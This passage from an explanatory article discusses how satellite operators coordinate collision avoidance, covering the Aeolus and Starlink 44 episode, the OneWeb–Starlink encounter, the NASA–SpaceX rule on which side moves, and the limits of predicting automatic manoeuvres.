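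Holger Krag, the head of ESA's space safety work, saw a benefit in SpaceX's firm refusal to move Starlink 44. "It was at least clear who had to react," he said, according to International Business Times. ESA could plan on the satellite holding its course. But the refusal was five days old by the time Aeolus moved. If someone at SpaceX had received the later alert and moved Starlink 44 without telling ESA, both satellites could have moved to higher orbits.

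### OneWeb, 2021: switching the automation off

In spring 2021 a satellite of OneWeb, a rival internet company, passed close to a Starlink satellite while climbing to its working orbit. OneWeb told reporters that military warnings had put the probability of a collision above 1 percent, and that SpaceX had switched off automatic avoidance on the Starlink satellite so that OneWeb could steer around it. SpaceX told the FCC that there had been no close call. It said the probability had never reached the threshold for a manoeuvre, the satellites would have missed each other anyway, and the two companies had coordinated successfully.

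The companies disagreed mainly about how dangerous the encounter was. They may have been quoting different estimates, since these can change a great deal as new tracking data arrive. Each also had a commercial reason to prefer its own version. By OneWeb's account, its staff could plan a safe path only after they knew that the Starlink satellite would not move by itself, so switching off the satellite's automation made it easier to avoid.

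### One moves, the other holds course

NASA and SpaceX had signed their agreement only weeks before. Under it, Starlink satellites move and NASA's spacecraft keep to their planned paths, so that the two do not "inadvertently maneuver into one another". NASA's teams therefore may not dodge on their own initiative, even when they are worried.

The agreement also covers cases where the rule would fail. If a Starlink satellite has a fault and cannot move, SpaceX must say so as soon as practical, and NASA's spacecraft may have to move instead. If NASA needs to change a spacecraft's path at short notice, it should give SpaceX at least eight hours' warning. SpaceX sends NASA and the military its predicted paths at least three times a day. Both sides promise only "reasonable efforts", and the agreement creates no new legal claims, so it works only while each side trusts the other to keep to it.

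Astronomy's *Who has the right of way in space?* says the arrangement gives NASA the right of way. In practice, this also requires NASA to be predictable, much as a ship with the right of way at sea has to keep its course and speed.

The rule's weakness is that only one side acts. SpaceX reports a different arrangement for satellites that pass through the altitudes where Starlink operates on their way to other orbits. The other operator is responsible for avoiding a collision while the encounter is still far off, and SpaceX takes over as it gets close. Both sides therefore have a chance to act, and if each failed independently once in 100 cases, both would fail once in 10,000. The arrangement requires SpaceX to receive the other satellite's new path before its own turn comes. Otherwise a Starlink satellite could steer away from the old path and into the new one.

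It matters less which operator moves than that both know which one will. For years NASA manoeuvred around Chinese satellites, the reverse of its arrangement with SpaceX. Alvin Drew, its director for space sustainability, described the usual message to China as "You hold still, we'll maneuver around you", according to *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*. On 1 October 2025 China's space agency contacted NASA first and offered to manoeuvre while NASA held still, which Drew said had never happened before. The Space Review reports that others at the conference where Drew spoke also found China more willing to coordinate, but could not tell whether this was because it cared more about safety in orbit or because it had more satellites of its own to lose.

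### Can outsiders predict an automatic satellite?

The OneWeb encounter raises a general objection to automatic avoidance. A satellite that manoeuvres automatically may be safe from its owner's point of view but still be a moving obstacle for other operators. They can telephone its control room to ask about planned manoeuvres, but the satellite's software may change the plan after the call.

Starlink's own figures show that this is a real problem. The newer Starlink satellites average 46 avoidance manoeuvres a year. If these come at random, the chance that a given satellite makes at least one in the next seven days is

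1 − e^(−46 × 7/365) = 59 percent.

Someone planning a week ahead should therefore expect the path to change. SpaceX's main reply is that it publishes new predictions several times a day. Over the eight hours between two military screenings, the same calculation gives only a 4 percent chance that the path will change, and less if the published path already includes the next manoeuvre. Frequent updates solve most of the problem for an operator who checks them until shortly before his own manoeuvre, but they help little if he plans a burn on Friday and does not check again over the weekend.

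A right-of-way rule is another answer to the objection. Under NASA's agreement, NASA does not have to predict which way a Starlink satellite will go, as long as its own spacecraft holds its course. The rule works only between operators that have agreed to it. Two automatic fleets, each programmed to move first, would again face the problem shown in the two-by-two table unless their operators had agreed which one gives way.

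SpaceX, in turn, complains that other operators are unpredictable. In its 2026 report, it writes that some go long periods without publishing their paths, manoeuvre without warning, or send physically impossible predictions. It says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither paths nor contact details. Five of the ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often were Chinese. According to Bela, both sides have complained about safety problems caused by the other's large constellations.

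The report also lists 22 cases in which a Starlink satellite failed to reduce the risk as far as intended:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking, mostly of objects that could not steer | 12 |
| Newly launched objects without adequate predictions | 5 |
| Warnings delayed by an outage of the military's data-sharing website | 3 |
| Steerable satellites whose operators gave a poor prediction or none | 2 |

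Only the last two cases clearly involved another operator's unpredictable satellite. Most of the others came from poor measurements, which also contributed to the failures of Tsibliyev and DART. SpaceX compiled the list itself, and it has an interest in blaming outside data. The list also leaves out any trouble that Starlink's manoeuvres caused for others, which is what the objection is about. Few other operators have to publish such reports, so nobody can compare SpaceX's list with theirs.

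After the Aeolus manoeuvre, ESA proposed replacing telephone calls and emails with "machine generated, coordinated and conflict-free manoeuvre decisions", as SpaceWar's *ESA spacecraft dodges large constellation* (2019) reported. This would be a slower TCAS for satellites. Airliners can coordinate because their computers share one standard and one radio link, but no equivalent covers all satellite operators. In October 2025 the US Commerce Department was working on a Traffic Coordination System for Space, according to Payload's *China Calls NASA On Orbital Conjunction*. Such a service can compare the paths that operators send it, but it cannot predict a manoeuvre that an operator does not disclose.
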